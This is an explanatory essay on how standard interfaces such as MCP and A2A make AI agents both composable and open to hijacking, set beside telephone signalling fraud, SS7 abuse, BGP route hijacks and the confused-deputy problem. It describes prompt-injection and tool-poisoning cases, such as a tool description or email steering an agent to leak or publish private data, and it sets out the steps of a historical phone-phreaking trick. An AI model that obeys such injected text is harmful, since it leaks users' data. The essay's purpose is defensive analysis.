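# Composability and hijackability of AI agent components: how standard interfaces make agents easier to build and easier to take over

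## Components, interfaces and hijacking in agent systems

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision, for example by searching files, sending email, running code or placing an order. Developers rarely write a whole agent. They take a model from one company, connect it to tools and databases that other people maintain, add guidance files, and sometimes pass part of the work to a second agent. Shared interfaces make this possible. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024.

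Several of the features that make agents easy to assemble from parts also help attackers. The parts exchange text, and the model that reads it may act on a sentence that came from someone other than its user. One hostile or faulty part can then steer the rest.

### What makes a part a component

The vocabulary of components and interfaces comes from software engineering. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that rotates the words of each line of a text and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The first design had a module for each processing step, and all the modules worked directly on the same tables in memory. The second had a separate module for each design decision that was likely to change. If the programmer later decided to store the lines differently, every module in the first design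 would need changes, but only one in the second. The second design follows a principle Parnas called information hiding, which says that a module's interface should "reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". Its interfaces consisted mainly of function names and the number and types of their parameters.

Parnas had teams on a single project in mind, whereas *What a component is and is not* (Szyperski, 2002) deals with parts that one party makes and strangers combine. It defines a software component as "a unit of composition with contractually specified interfaces and explicit context dependencies only". Third parties can deploy it independently and compose it with other components. "Context" means the surrounding system, and the component must declare everything it relies on there. A queue, for instance, offers one operation for adding items and another for removing them, and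 lists some form of stable storage as a dependency. The installer has to supply the storage but can ignore the code. The makers of a component and the makers of its clients work "in mutual ignorance", as Szyperski puts it, so they share only the contract.

A component of an agent system is any part that someone can add or replace separately: a model, a tool, a server, a skill (a package of written guidance), a memory store or another agent. This is looser than Szyperski's definition, which rules out observable state so that any copy will do as well as any other. A memory store exists to hold state. An interface is the agreed form in which components describe themselves, call each other and return results, and composability is the degree to which separately made components work together without custom work for each pair. Five properties do most of the work:

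- Other software can discover the component while running. An MCP server answers a standard request with a list of its tools.
- The component describes itself, so the application's developer need not have heard of it.
- Its inputs and outputs have a known form.
- Someone can replace it with another that does the same job.
- It needs no knowledge of its neighbours.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes most of this explicit. Servers should be "extremely easy to build" and "highly composable", and they should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The protocol supports replacement less well. In the talk *From Copy-Paste to Composition*, Mannix, an engineer at Walmart, gives the example of an agent that alerts engineers through the messaging service Slack. If the company moves to Microsoft Teams, the agent's job stays the same, but the new tool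 has a different name, description and parameters, because the protocol doesn't define interfaces separately from particular tools. A conventional program would need an adapter to use the new tool, but a language model can usually adjust by reading the new description.

### What a shared protocol saves

Without a standard, connecting ten applications to fifty tools takes 10 × 50 = 500 connectors, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. An eleventh application would then need one more implementation instead of fifty more connectors. Mannix, who is scathing about MCP's design, still thinks the protocol was necessary for this reason.

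The 60 implementations still yield all 500 connections. When programmers wrote connectors by hand, someone had to look at each pair before it could work. Now a pair can work without anyone having looked at it, which is part of the work saved.

Adoption has been very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The monthly figure had been just over 90 million a year earlier, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put it above 400 million in July. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but actual calls have risen too. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026),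 ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August were 98 times their January level, though the foundation, which hosts the protocol, gives only the ratio. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of July, the monitoring company Honeycomb says agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

The number of possible connections also grows quickly when agents call other agents, since twenty agents form 190 pairs. The leading standard for these connections is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organizations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to the agent. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phones' built-in assistant to the agents inside apps. Version 1.0, released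 in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the cards. These help establish who published a card, but not whether the agent behind it behaves well. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the protocol doesn't cover what an agent does inside its own process. This fits Parnas's principle of information hiding, but the calling agent has to take a good deal on trust.

### One exchange, step by step

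MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the same machine or over the Internet. The client is a connector inside the host, and the host creates one for each server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, uses a weather service as its example. With that service, a question about whether to take a coat in New York would go as follows.

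1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. Since July 2026 every such request stands alone, with no session behind it.
2. The server returns an entry for each tool. This one has the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and an input schema, a formal statement of permitted inputs, which requires a single piece of text called `location`.
3. The host combines the tools of all its servers into one registry, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, and passes it to the model. The descriptions are now in the model's context: all the text a model reads before it produces its next output, whatever its source. Hosts with many servers can load descriptions only as the need arises.
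4. The model compares the user's question with the descriptions and chooses `get_weather`, with "New York" as the location.
5. The client sends the choice to the server as a `tools/call` request.
6. The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text: 72°F, partly cloudy. The host adds the line to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

Software can check some of what passes back and forth, and the rest is prose.

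| Field | Who writes it | What software can check | What remains free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Server's author | Length and permitted characters | The choice of words |
| Description | Server's author | That it is text | All of it |
| Input schema | Server's author | That it is a valid schema | The description of each parameter |
| Arguments of a call | Model | Their match with the input schema; servers must validate them | The contents of any text parameter |
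| Text result | Server | That it is a text block | All of it |
| Structured result | Server | Its match with an output schema, if the server has published one; clients should validate it | The contents of any text field |
| Annotations on behaviour | Server's author | Their format | Their truth; clients must distrust them unless they trust the server |

Schema validation offers less protection than it appears to. The specification's example output schema for weather data has a number for the temperature and a text field for the conditions. A validator would reject "warm" as a temperature, but it would accept a paragraph of orders to the model in the conditions field as readily as "partly cloudy". Error messages are also a concern, because clients should pass them to the model so that it can change its approach and retry. The share of prose in what servers supply is also growing. Anthropic's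 *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces that, since November 2026, a server can supply written workflows and playbooks alongside its tools.

### Authority and hijacking

A component's authority consists of the files, accounts and credentials it can use and the actions it can take. The weather server has almost none, but the host that reads its output may have access to the user's mailbox, source code and payment details. Hijacking means making a component use its own authority for an attacker's purpose. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Because the component already has access, the attacker does not need to break a password or exploit a programming error. Hijackability is how easily an attacker who controls one component, or its messages, can gain control of others.

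Composition matters because the authority of each tool adds up in the agent's context. Mannix borrows an example from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls it the "lethal trifecta": a tool that reads untrusted content, a tool that reaches private data, and a tool that can send something outside the system. An agent might read email, look up customers' addresses and write the company blog. An incoming email could then direct it to find the current user's home address and publish it. Each tool would do what its author intended, and any two without the third would be manageable. The combination is easy to assemble by accident. A tool that fetches web pages supplies two of the three parts, because it brings in untrusted content and can send private data out in the address of the page it requests.

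MCP's isolation rule only partly protects an agent. A server cannot read another server's messages, but its own text still enters the context that the model uses to operate every other tool. Mannix compares this to importing a mathematics library and having its entire source code spill into the main program, so that tool developers end up writing "half the program" of an agent they have never seen. Parnas's interfaces hid a module's inner workings and exposed a few names and types. An MCP server also hides its workings, but it adds prose to the context in which the model makes decisions.

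Mannix's remedy is a layer of "virtual tools" between server and model, where the agent's owner renames tools, rewrites their descriptions, removes unneeded parameters and fixes others to set values. The owner then controls the wording the model sees before it calls a tool. But someone has to write and maintain these overrides for each agent, which brings back some of the work the shared protocol saved. Rewriting a description also doesn't change the text a tool returns.

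### Why text can take control

Prompt injection is the usual means of hijacking a model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. *LTBD* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes a model that receives a trusted instruction *I* and external data *D*. The attacker inserts text *A* into the data, so the model reads *I* together with *D′* = *D* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ stands for insertion. A secure model would carry out *I* and treat *A* as data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses the difference between the presence of an injection and its success, since a model may read an injected instruction without following it. Experiments therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal, and studies differ in what they count as the goal.

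An ordinary interface limits what a sender can request. If a function that takes a city name receives the wrong city, the damage is confined to what the function does with that name. A language model accepts any text, and it may respond by calling any tool in its registry. This generality makes agents easy to assemble, because a model can use a tool its developers never saw, given a one-sentence description, and can handle small mismatches that would stop a conventional program. It also means that a weather report can contain a request about email, which the model will receive as valid input and have the tools to carry out.

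A reliable marker separating instructions from data would help. Applications do label parts of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and model makers train their models to give those labels different weight. But the whole context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the same network layers process all of it. The labels are part of that input, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to separate instructions from data, assumes that attackers cannot alter the real labels, but warns that they can still mislead the model by writing imitation labels into the data. *LTBD* learns four special delimiters to mark instructions and data, without changing the model itself. The delimiters may make the model more likely to keep the two separate, but nothing in the network guarantees that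 it will.

Computer processors can mark a region of memory as executable or as writable and refuse to let it be both, so that data from outside cannot run as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats an equivalent for the context window as an open research problem and leaves open whether one is attainable. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of numerical representation with no enforced separation between them. The proof still allows for a model that resists nearly every attack anyone tries, and for controls outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the separation has to happen outside the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre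 takes a similar view in *prompt injection is not sql injection*, which recommends regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

Even a perfect label would not fully solve the problem, because users often want an agent to act on instructions it finds in data, as in "do what the client asks in this email" or "follow the setup steps on that page". *SecPO* excludes such cases from its definition of prompt injection, along with those in which the agent must decide for itself which text to trust. That is a reasonable simplification for a training method, but it leaves out a good part of everyday office work.

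### Where a takeover starts

A component is hostile if its author, or someone who has since gained control of it, means harm. A hostile weather server, for example, could add a sentence to its tool description telling the model to include the user's private notes in every request, a technique called tool poisoning. Checking who made a component and reading its descriptions before installing it helps, but this protection may not last because MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time.

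A legitimate component can also carry hostile text. An email tool that returns an attacker's message word for word is working correctly. Its code has no fault to find, its publisher is genuine, and the attacker needs only the victim's email address. The tool can't simply remove everything that looks like an instruction, because ordinary email is full of instructions.

A faulty component can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a server is supposed to report temperatures in Celsius but sends 72, a Fahrenheit reading. The value passes the schema check because it is a number, and an agent that plans events may cancel an outdoor party because of the apparent heat. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes how a fact invented by a model, fairly harmless in a chat window, can lead to a mistaken payment or a corrupted database once agents act on it, and can spread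 through a chain of services that trust one another. This is not hijacking, since nobody intends the error. But the error spreads by the same route, and a filter that searches for malicious instructions will miss it because the message contains none.

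## Telephone signalling and Internet routing

The long-distance telephone network and the Internet used shared interfaces to connect different owners' equipment long before AI agents existed, and in both, a single participant could end up controlling the rest. American telephone trunks carried the network's commands on the same channel as customers' voices, much as a free-text tool description mixes facts about a tool with anything else its author wants the model to read. Internet routers keep their commands separate from users' traffic, but they still misdirected traffic because each network accepted the routes its neighbours announced.

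### Tones on the voice channel

A trunk is a telephone line between two exchanges. The exchange at one end has to signal the start of a call, the number being called and the end of the call. Early automatic exchanges did this by switching a direct current, which worked only over fairly short distances, and many newer long-distance lines had no path for direct current. *Single-Frequency Signaling System for Supervision and Dialing over Long-Distance Telephone Trunks* (Newell and Weaver, 1951) describes a system from Bell Telephone Laboratories that instead used a tone within the range of the human voice. Because such a tone "passes as readily as speech" along a trunk, exchanges could send signals over any line that carried speech adequately, whatever its length or construction.

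In this code, a steady tone meant the trunk was idle or the call had ended, and silence meant the trunk was in use. To dial, an exchange sent short bursts of tone, one for the digit 1, two for 2 and so on. The first version used a tone of 1,600 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes a later, cheaper version at 2,600 Hz for lines that could carry the higher tone.

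A receiver at each end monitored the line for the tone throughout the call, so the engineers had to stop ordinary speech from setting it off. They relied mainly on a "guard" circuit, which used sound at other frequencies to oppose the signal. Speech spreads its energy across many frequencies, so it mostly cancelled itself out. The 1951 design produced fewer than one false signal per 1,000 conversations. In later observations on circuits out of New York, Weaver and Newell traced 69 false signals at 2,600 Hz. Speech caused 48, electrical disturbances in the circuit caused 10, and an adult whistling caused two.

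Those are good figures for accidents, but they say little about a caller who makes the tone on purpose. A whistle is also close to a pure note, which gives the guard circuit very little to work with. Phil Lapsley's history of telephone hacking, *Exploding the Phone*, tells how Joe Engressia, a student at the University of South Florida, bet another student a dollar in 1968 that he could whistle a free long-distance call. It worked like this:

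1. Engressia dialled a free long-distance number, such as directory assistance. The local exchange took a trunk, removed the tone from it and registered a call that cost nothing.
2. He gave one long whistle at 2,600 Hz. To the far exchange this was the idle signal, so it dropped the call. The local exchange had sent no such signal and went on holding the trunk for him.
3. He stopped whistling. The far exchange treated the end of the tone as a new request for the line and waited for a number.
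4. He whistled the number in short bursts. For the area code 212 he gave two, then one, then two. The far exchange put the call through.

Engressia later charged other students $1 a call, when AT&T charged about $2.60 for a five-minute cross-country call. He was caught after he whistled two bursts too few and reached Montreal (514) instead of Long Island (516).

Most people can't whistle that accurately, but a small electronic device called a blue box could produce the 2,600 Hz tone and the paired tones that exchanges used for faster dialling. In a 1971 magazine article by Ron Rosenbaum, which Slate republished as *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011), a maker of the boxes says that one gives its owner "the power of a super operator". The boast was fair because the far exchange was a confused deputy, with the authority to route a call almost anywhere but no way to tell from a tone who had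 sent it.

### Moving control off the line

The remedy was common-channel signalling, in which the computers that run the exchanges send each other commands over separate data links that customers cannot access. No receiver on such a trunk detects tones, so a 2,600 Hz whistle has no effect on it. The first lesson of the telephone case is to keep control out of the channel that carries content.

Bell's engineers had known the principle for decades and had tried a mechanical version on trunks between New York and Philadelphia in 1922. The modern system went into service only in May 1976, on a link between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago, according to *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978). The paper mentions fraud only briefly in its case for the system and gives more space to speed, cost and the new services that a richer set of signals would allow. Tone signalling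 could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect a call over several links, and Ritchie and Menard expected the new system to cut that to about two seconds.

They also explain why the change took so long. The limits of tone signalling had been clear for years, but tones suited electromechanical exchanges and the company had invested heavily in the existing equipment. Even the 1978 plan projected that the new system would cover only about 80% of the trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985. International calls were further behind. Every undersea cable still used System No. 5, a standard that put tones of 2,400 and 2,600 Hz on the customer's own circuit.

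### A network that believed its members

Putting signalling on a separate channel kept customers away from the controls but did not keep out other telephone companies. Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a common-channel standard also from the 1970s, became the interface that operators around the world share. *Fixing the Cell Network Flaw That Lets Hackers Drain Bank Accounts* (Wired, 2017) credits SS7 with letting a text message reach a phone roaming on a foreign network. The foreign network reports that the phone has arrived, the home network records the new location, and later calls and texts go there. SS7 is very composable because the two operators need no custom link for this.

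The home network has to trust the report. Schneier (2017), in *Criminals are Now Exploiting SS7 Flaws to Hack Smartphone Two-Factor Authentication Systems*, quotes a Motherboard article by the journalist Joseph Cox: "the network believes whatever you tell it". Miller and Lange (2026), in *Bad Connection*, an investigation for the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, explain that SS7's designers intended the protocol for a trusted community of operators. It cannot authenticate the source of a message, encrypt the contents or detect tampering.

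Criminals used this to empty German bank accounts in January 2017. According to Finextra's *Hackers exploit SS7 telco flaw to raid German bank accounts*, they first used phishing to collect victims' bank log-ins and phone numbers. They then used SS7 to redirect the victims' text messages, including the one-time codes with which German banks confirmed transfers. O2-Telefónica, whose customers lost the money, said the attack came "from the network of a foreign provider" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mobile Hackers Intercept Bank 2FA to Drain Accounts*). The thieves did not need to touch the victims' phones, because the operator's own equipment accepted a false instruction about where to send the texts and delivered the codes to the thieves.

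Researchers had publicized the weakness in 2014. *SS7 security vulnerability*, a statement from the rival operator Deutsche Telekom, says that the company's own customers were never at risk because it had already introduced home routing, a safeguard that passes incoming texts through the customer's own network first, and had since added other defences. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that an operator could give its customers some protection without waiting for other operators to act.

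By then the trusted community mostly no longer existed. Cox's article cites a German newspaper's report that SS7 access was on sale for around 1,000 euros. Miller and Lange count more than a thousand mobile operators on the network. Firms that look up numbers or send bulk messages are also connected, and their customers can gain indirect access. In November 2024 someone tried to locate a company executive by sending commands through several 3G and 4G networks, using the signalling addresses of real operators. Miller and Lange suspect a commercial surveillance vendor, but they do not accuse the operators, because addresses can be leased or forged.

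Diameter, the protocol that took over this work for 4G, was supposed to be safer because it supports encryption and can authenticate one operator to another. Miller and Lange found that operators have mostly left these protections unused and still trust each other. An attacker with access to both protocols can also switch between them, because phones often register with the old and new networks at the same time.

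Authentication would not have been enough in the most recent case. Enea's *The Enemy Within. Tracking LIMINAL PANDA and SilentAir through Mobile Networks* (2026) names a previously unknown group, SilentAir, that worked from compromised equipment inside Asian mobile operators, as Daws (2026) reports in *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Hacked Asian Telcos Used to Intercept Taiwanese Calls and Texts* that its targets included Taiwanese calls and texts. The group used false signalling to change the routing for chosen subscribers, and log-in codes for some of them began to arrive immediately after the interception started. Wes (2026), in *The Trusted Carrier Was Also the Attack Source*, takes this as a sign that the group was trying to get into other accounts, though there is no proof that it succeeded. Enea sells signalling firewalls,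 so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

A signature on SilentAir's messages would have been genuine, because the equipment belonged to a genuine operator. The receiving network would have had to check the claim itself, such as whether a phone that was in Taipei a minute ago could now be in another country. The second lesson is to verify what each participant claims as well as who it is. SS7's designers had already applied the first lesson by completely separating the control channel from customers' voices, but this gave little protection once an attacker could get onto that channel.

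### How a small route beats a large one

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks called autonomous systems (AS), each with its own number. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it holds. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the front of the path and passes it on, until routers everywhere have a list of networks to go through to reach those addresses. Ordinary users can't issue BGP commands through their traffic, so control and content are separate here too.

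Engineers write a block as an address followed by a slash and a length. An IPv4 address (the older type) has 32 bits, and a /22 fixes the first 22. The remaining 10 bits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses. A /24 leaves 8 bits free, which gives 2⁸ = 256 addresses, a quarter of a /22. When a router has two routes that cover the same address, it uses the one with the longer fixed part, that is, the smaller block. It considers path length and other preferences only when the blocks are the same size.

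The rule is useful because it lets a company announce one large block from its headquarters while a branch office on another continent announces a small slice of it, and traffic for the branch goes straight there. Nobody has to coordinate the two announcements or ask the rest of the Internet for permission. But the rule also directs traffic to a network that announces the slice without any right to it.

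In February 2008 YouTube announced the address block 208.65.152.0/22 (208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255). All three addresses of its website were in the second quarter of that block, 208.65.153.0/24. On 24 February Pakistan's government ordered Internet providers to block the site. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), in *YouTube Hijacked*, think Pakistan Telecom set up an internal route that discarded all traffic for the /24. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote that day in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) that the company had put its own machines at YouTube's addresses. In both accounts, the route was meant for use inside Pakistan but spread beyond the country.

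*YouTube Hijacking*, a study by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates Internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, uses the registry's own monitoring data to reconstruct what followed. All times are UTC.

- At 18:47 Pakistan Telecom announced the /24 to PCCW Global, the company that carried its international traffic. PCCW passed it on. Within two minutes it had spread as far as it ever would, and traffic for YouTube was heading to Pakistan.
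- At 20:07 YouTube announced the same /24. The two blocks were now equal in size, so each router chose by path length and local policy. Pakistan Telecom kept some of the traffic.
- At 20:18 YouTube announced the two halves of the /24 as separate /25s. Any router that received these would send its traffic to YouTube.
- At 20:51 the Pakistani route began to appear with an extra copy of Pakistan Telecom's number in its path. The longer path made it less attractive, and more routers switched to YouTube.
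- At 21:01 PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes, which ended the diversion after two hours and 14 minutes.

In RIPE NCC's records, 105 monitored networks carried YouTube's /24, but only 21 carried one of the /25s. Many operators refuse very small blocks to keep their routing tables from filling up. Filters may also have hampered YouTube's earlier announcement of the /24. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, noted that, from his vantage point, YouTube's own transit providers seemed to have rejected it. A provider that accepts only the exact blocks its customer has registered will stop false announcements, but also a customer's hurried attempt to fix one.

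Karrenberg (2008) announced the study in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack*, writing that YouTube had become unreachable from "most, if not all, of the Internet". But according to the study itself, its monitors record announcements, not traffic, so nobody could work out from them how many sites were affected.

PCCW could have stopped the hijack by checking that its customer, Pakistan Telecom, had a right to the address block. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* describes trust in BGP as transitive, since each network that accepts a route vouches for it to the next. PCCW's neighbours accepted the route because they trusted PCCW, which had trusted Pakistan Telecom.

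### The same damage without an attacker

Network engineers call a diversion like this a hijack regardless of intent. Nobody seems to have meant to make YouTube unreachable outside Pakistan, and the best-known earlier case was a malfunction. *Pakistan hijacks YouTube* (2008), a contemporary account, calls the two incidents "fundamentally, the same problem".

At 11:30 on the morning of 25 April 1997, a customer sent AS7007, a small American Internet provider, 23,000 routes covering much of the Internet. The provider did not filter what that customer could announce. Bono (1997), in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, told other operators that the router then split the routes into more than 73,000 smaller blocks and stripped out their paths, for reasons he could not explain. It then announced them to Sprint, one of the large carriers.

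An attacker could hardly have done better. Routers prefer routes to smaller address blocks, so they chose the new routes over the originals. The new routes had also lost their old paths, so they seemed to start at AS7007 and looked short. Bono's staff cut the session with Sprint at 11:45, rebooted the router at noon and unplugged all their equipment at 12:15. Ten minutes later Sprint called to say it could still see the routes, although the router was off. Other networks had copied the announcements and were passing them back to one another. Providers around the world kept calling until about 4:45 p.m., and some of the routes remained on the West Coast until 7 p.m.

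Bono wrote that he was not sure he could reproduce the event if he tried. Checking whether AS7007 was entitled to announce those blocks would have caught all of it, even though there was no malicious intent to detect. His company later put filters on all its connections, which protected other networks from a repeat by AS7007. Those filters did not help eleven years later, when PCCW lacked the necessary filter.

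### Signed records and what they miss

The later fix bases that check on public records instead of what a provider remembers. The holder of an address block publishes a route origin authorization (ROA), a cryptographically signed statement of which AS may originate the block. In route origin validation, other networks compare incoming announcements with these records and can reject those that conflict. *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, presents ROAs and route origin validation as a cure for BGP's "trust by default". If no record covers an announcement, it counts as unknown, and networks normally accept it.

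A record can also include a maximum length, which sets the smallest slice that the holder allows. YouTube had no such record in 2008. The table compares what a strict record and a looser one would have done for YouTube's /22.

| Announcement | Record allows only the /22 | Record allows slices down to /24 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's usual /22 | Valid | Valid |
| Pakistan Telecom's /24, with Pakistan Telecom as origin | Invalid | Invalid |
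| YouTube's emergency /24 | Invalid | Valid |
| YouTube's emergency /25s | Invalid | Invalid |
| An attacker's /24, with a made-up path that ends at YouTube | Invalid | Valid |
| An attacker's /22, with a made-up path that ends at YouTube | Valid | Valid |

Either record would have caught Pakistan Telecom's announcement. It would also have caught the AS7007 incident, because AS7007's router had announced itself as the origin of other networks' address blocks. But the strict record also rejects YouTube's own repair until YouTube publishes a new record. The looser record allows the repair but can also let a forged announcement through.

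The last two rows are possible because validation checks only the origin, the final number in the path. A network can invent a path that ends with the right number and put itself in the middle. Honest mistakes can pass validation too. If the router at AS7007 had left the paths intact, every origin would have been correct, and only strict limits on length would have exposed the fault. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites a July 2026 paper by Antonio Prado that describes four classes of routing attack "nobody is validating".

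A newer type of record, the autonomous system provider authorization (ASPA), addresses part of this gap. A network lists the providers that may carry its routes, and others can then reject a path that runs through a network that shouldn't be on it. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that use of these records grew very fast, from almost nothing to about 0.5% of networks. Two regional registries had only just made the records easy to publish, RIPE NCC during 2025 and its North American counterpart by January 2026.

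Signed records also give attackers a different target, the accounts used to manage them. On 3 January 2024 an intruder logged in to the account that Orange España, a Spanish operator, held with RIPE NCC. The password, "ripeadmin", was in a collection of stolen credentials. The intruder changed the company's records so that many of its real routes became invalid. The changed records were properly signed, so networks that validated routes dropped the real ones, as they should. Kentik (2025), a network monitoring company, calls it the first use of origin validation to knock a network offline. Signed claims for MCP servers would be vulnerable to the same attack, since a signature proves only that someone held the key or the password.

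### Waiting for everyone else

The Spanish outage was in a way a sign of progress, because it could happen only once enough networks were rejecting invalid routes. Reaching that point took a long time, as RIPE NCC's members were already discussing digital certificates for addresses in 2008, according to its study of the YouTube incident. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that records first covered a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. Ipregistry puts coverage at 67.43% of all announced routes on 29 June 2026 (1,065,730 of 1,580,470). According to Kentik, China had been the largest holdout until its networks published records for most of their routes within a few weeks.

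Those figures count only published records. A record protects its owner only where other networks check it, and a network that checks records is protected only against hijacks of blocks whose owners have published them. If records cover 67% of routes, half of all networks reject invalid announcements, and the two are unrelated, then for a randomly chosen block and network the defence works in about a third of cases (0.67 × 0.5). Early adopters gain little, because at 10% for each the defence would work in only 1% of cases.

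In practice, some networks' checks matter much more than others', because networks depend on one another. A small network that discards a false /24 falls back on the correct /22 and sends the packets to its provider. If the provider has accepted the /24, the packets still go to the hijacker. A large carrier that validates routes protects everyone who would otherwise reach the hijacker through it. In 2008, one check at PCCW would have done more good than a thousand at the edges of the Internet. Sparkle is one of the biggest international carriers, so it was a substantial gain when it began to reject invalid routes in February 2026, as reported in IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*. Kentik has also found that deliberately invalid test routes now spread less widely than they used to, while valid ones spread further.

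Validation still lags behind publication. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that publishing a record carries little risk and clearly benefits the network that does it. Operators put off validation because they worry about dropping legitimate traffic, and because old systems and customers' incomplete records make such mistakes more likely. A provider that rejects a genuine route by accident soon gets complaints from its own customers, while the victim of a false route it lets through may be a distant video site.

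## The misled compiler and the injected database query

One program can also take control of another inside a single computer. At a timesharing company in the 1970s, a compiler used its own authority to do something its customer had no right to do, because it had no way to keep two people's authority apart. The customer sent it no hidden command. Later, websites inserted text that visitors had typed into forms into their own database commands. The databases ran commands hidden in that text because they had no way to tell the website's commands from the visitors' data. An AI agent can have both problems at once.

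### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare had also made it collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

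The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm.

| What the compiler writes | For whom | Whose authority allows it | Result |
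|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, to (SYSX)STAT | The company | The compiler's | As intended |
| Debugging output, to the customer's own file | The customer | The customer's | As intended |
| Debugging output, to (SYSX)BILL | The customer | The compiler's | Billing records lost |

Checking the compiler's permissions more carefully would not have helped, because the compiler did have permission to write to the billing file. The customer did not, but the operating system could not detect that the compiler was making this request for the customer. As Hardy puts it, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify which one's authority to use.

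The obvious repairs all fail. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write to SYSX either, because some people may legitimately write to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the list of banned files whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

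Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when first written. It became wrong when someone gave the compiler the licence for an unrelated purpose, without changing that code. To notice the problem, that person would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. The same thing can happen to an agent when its owner connects one more tool.

Tymshare's engineers then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler used the customer's authority, the request to open (SYSX)BILL would properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also became so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

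### Passing the right along with the name

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), had compared it to a ticket whose holder needs no other proof of authorization. With capabilities, the compiler would work like this:

1. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX.
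2. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it.
3. The compiler writes the statistics using the company's capability and the debugging output using the customer's. It never looks up a file by name.

A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name has no effect. The compiler therefore no longer has to judge whether a request is proper. It can still write to any file the customer is entitled to use, including files its developers did not know about, so the repair leaves it just as composable.

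*Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, attributes the accident to "too much ambient authority", meaning authority that applies to everything a program does, whether or not the program requests it. The slides give the file descriptor, a handle for one open file, as an example of a capability. When someone at a Unix command line directs a program's output to a file, the command shell opens the file with that person's rights and gives the program only the handle.

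Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists (lists of who may use each file), because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He had feared that capabilities would fill up the computer's storage. He also calls their performance excellent, but he gives no measurements and worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system of this kind. The greater difficulty is switching to capabilities when software is already running. Hardy wanted them to be a system's foundation because, by his account, systems that added them to existing mechanisms sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both.

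### Three warnings from 1975

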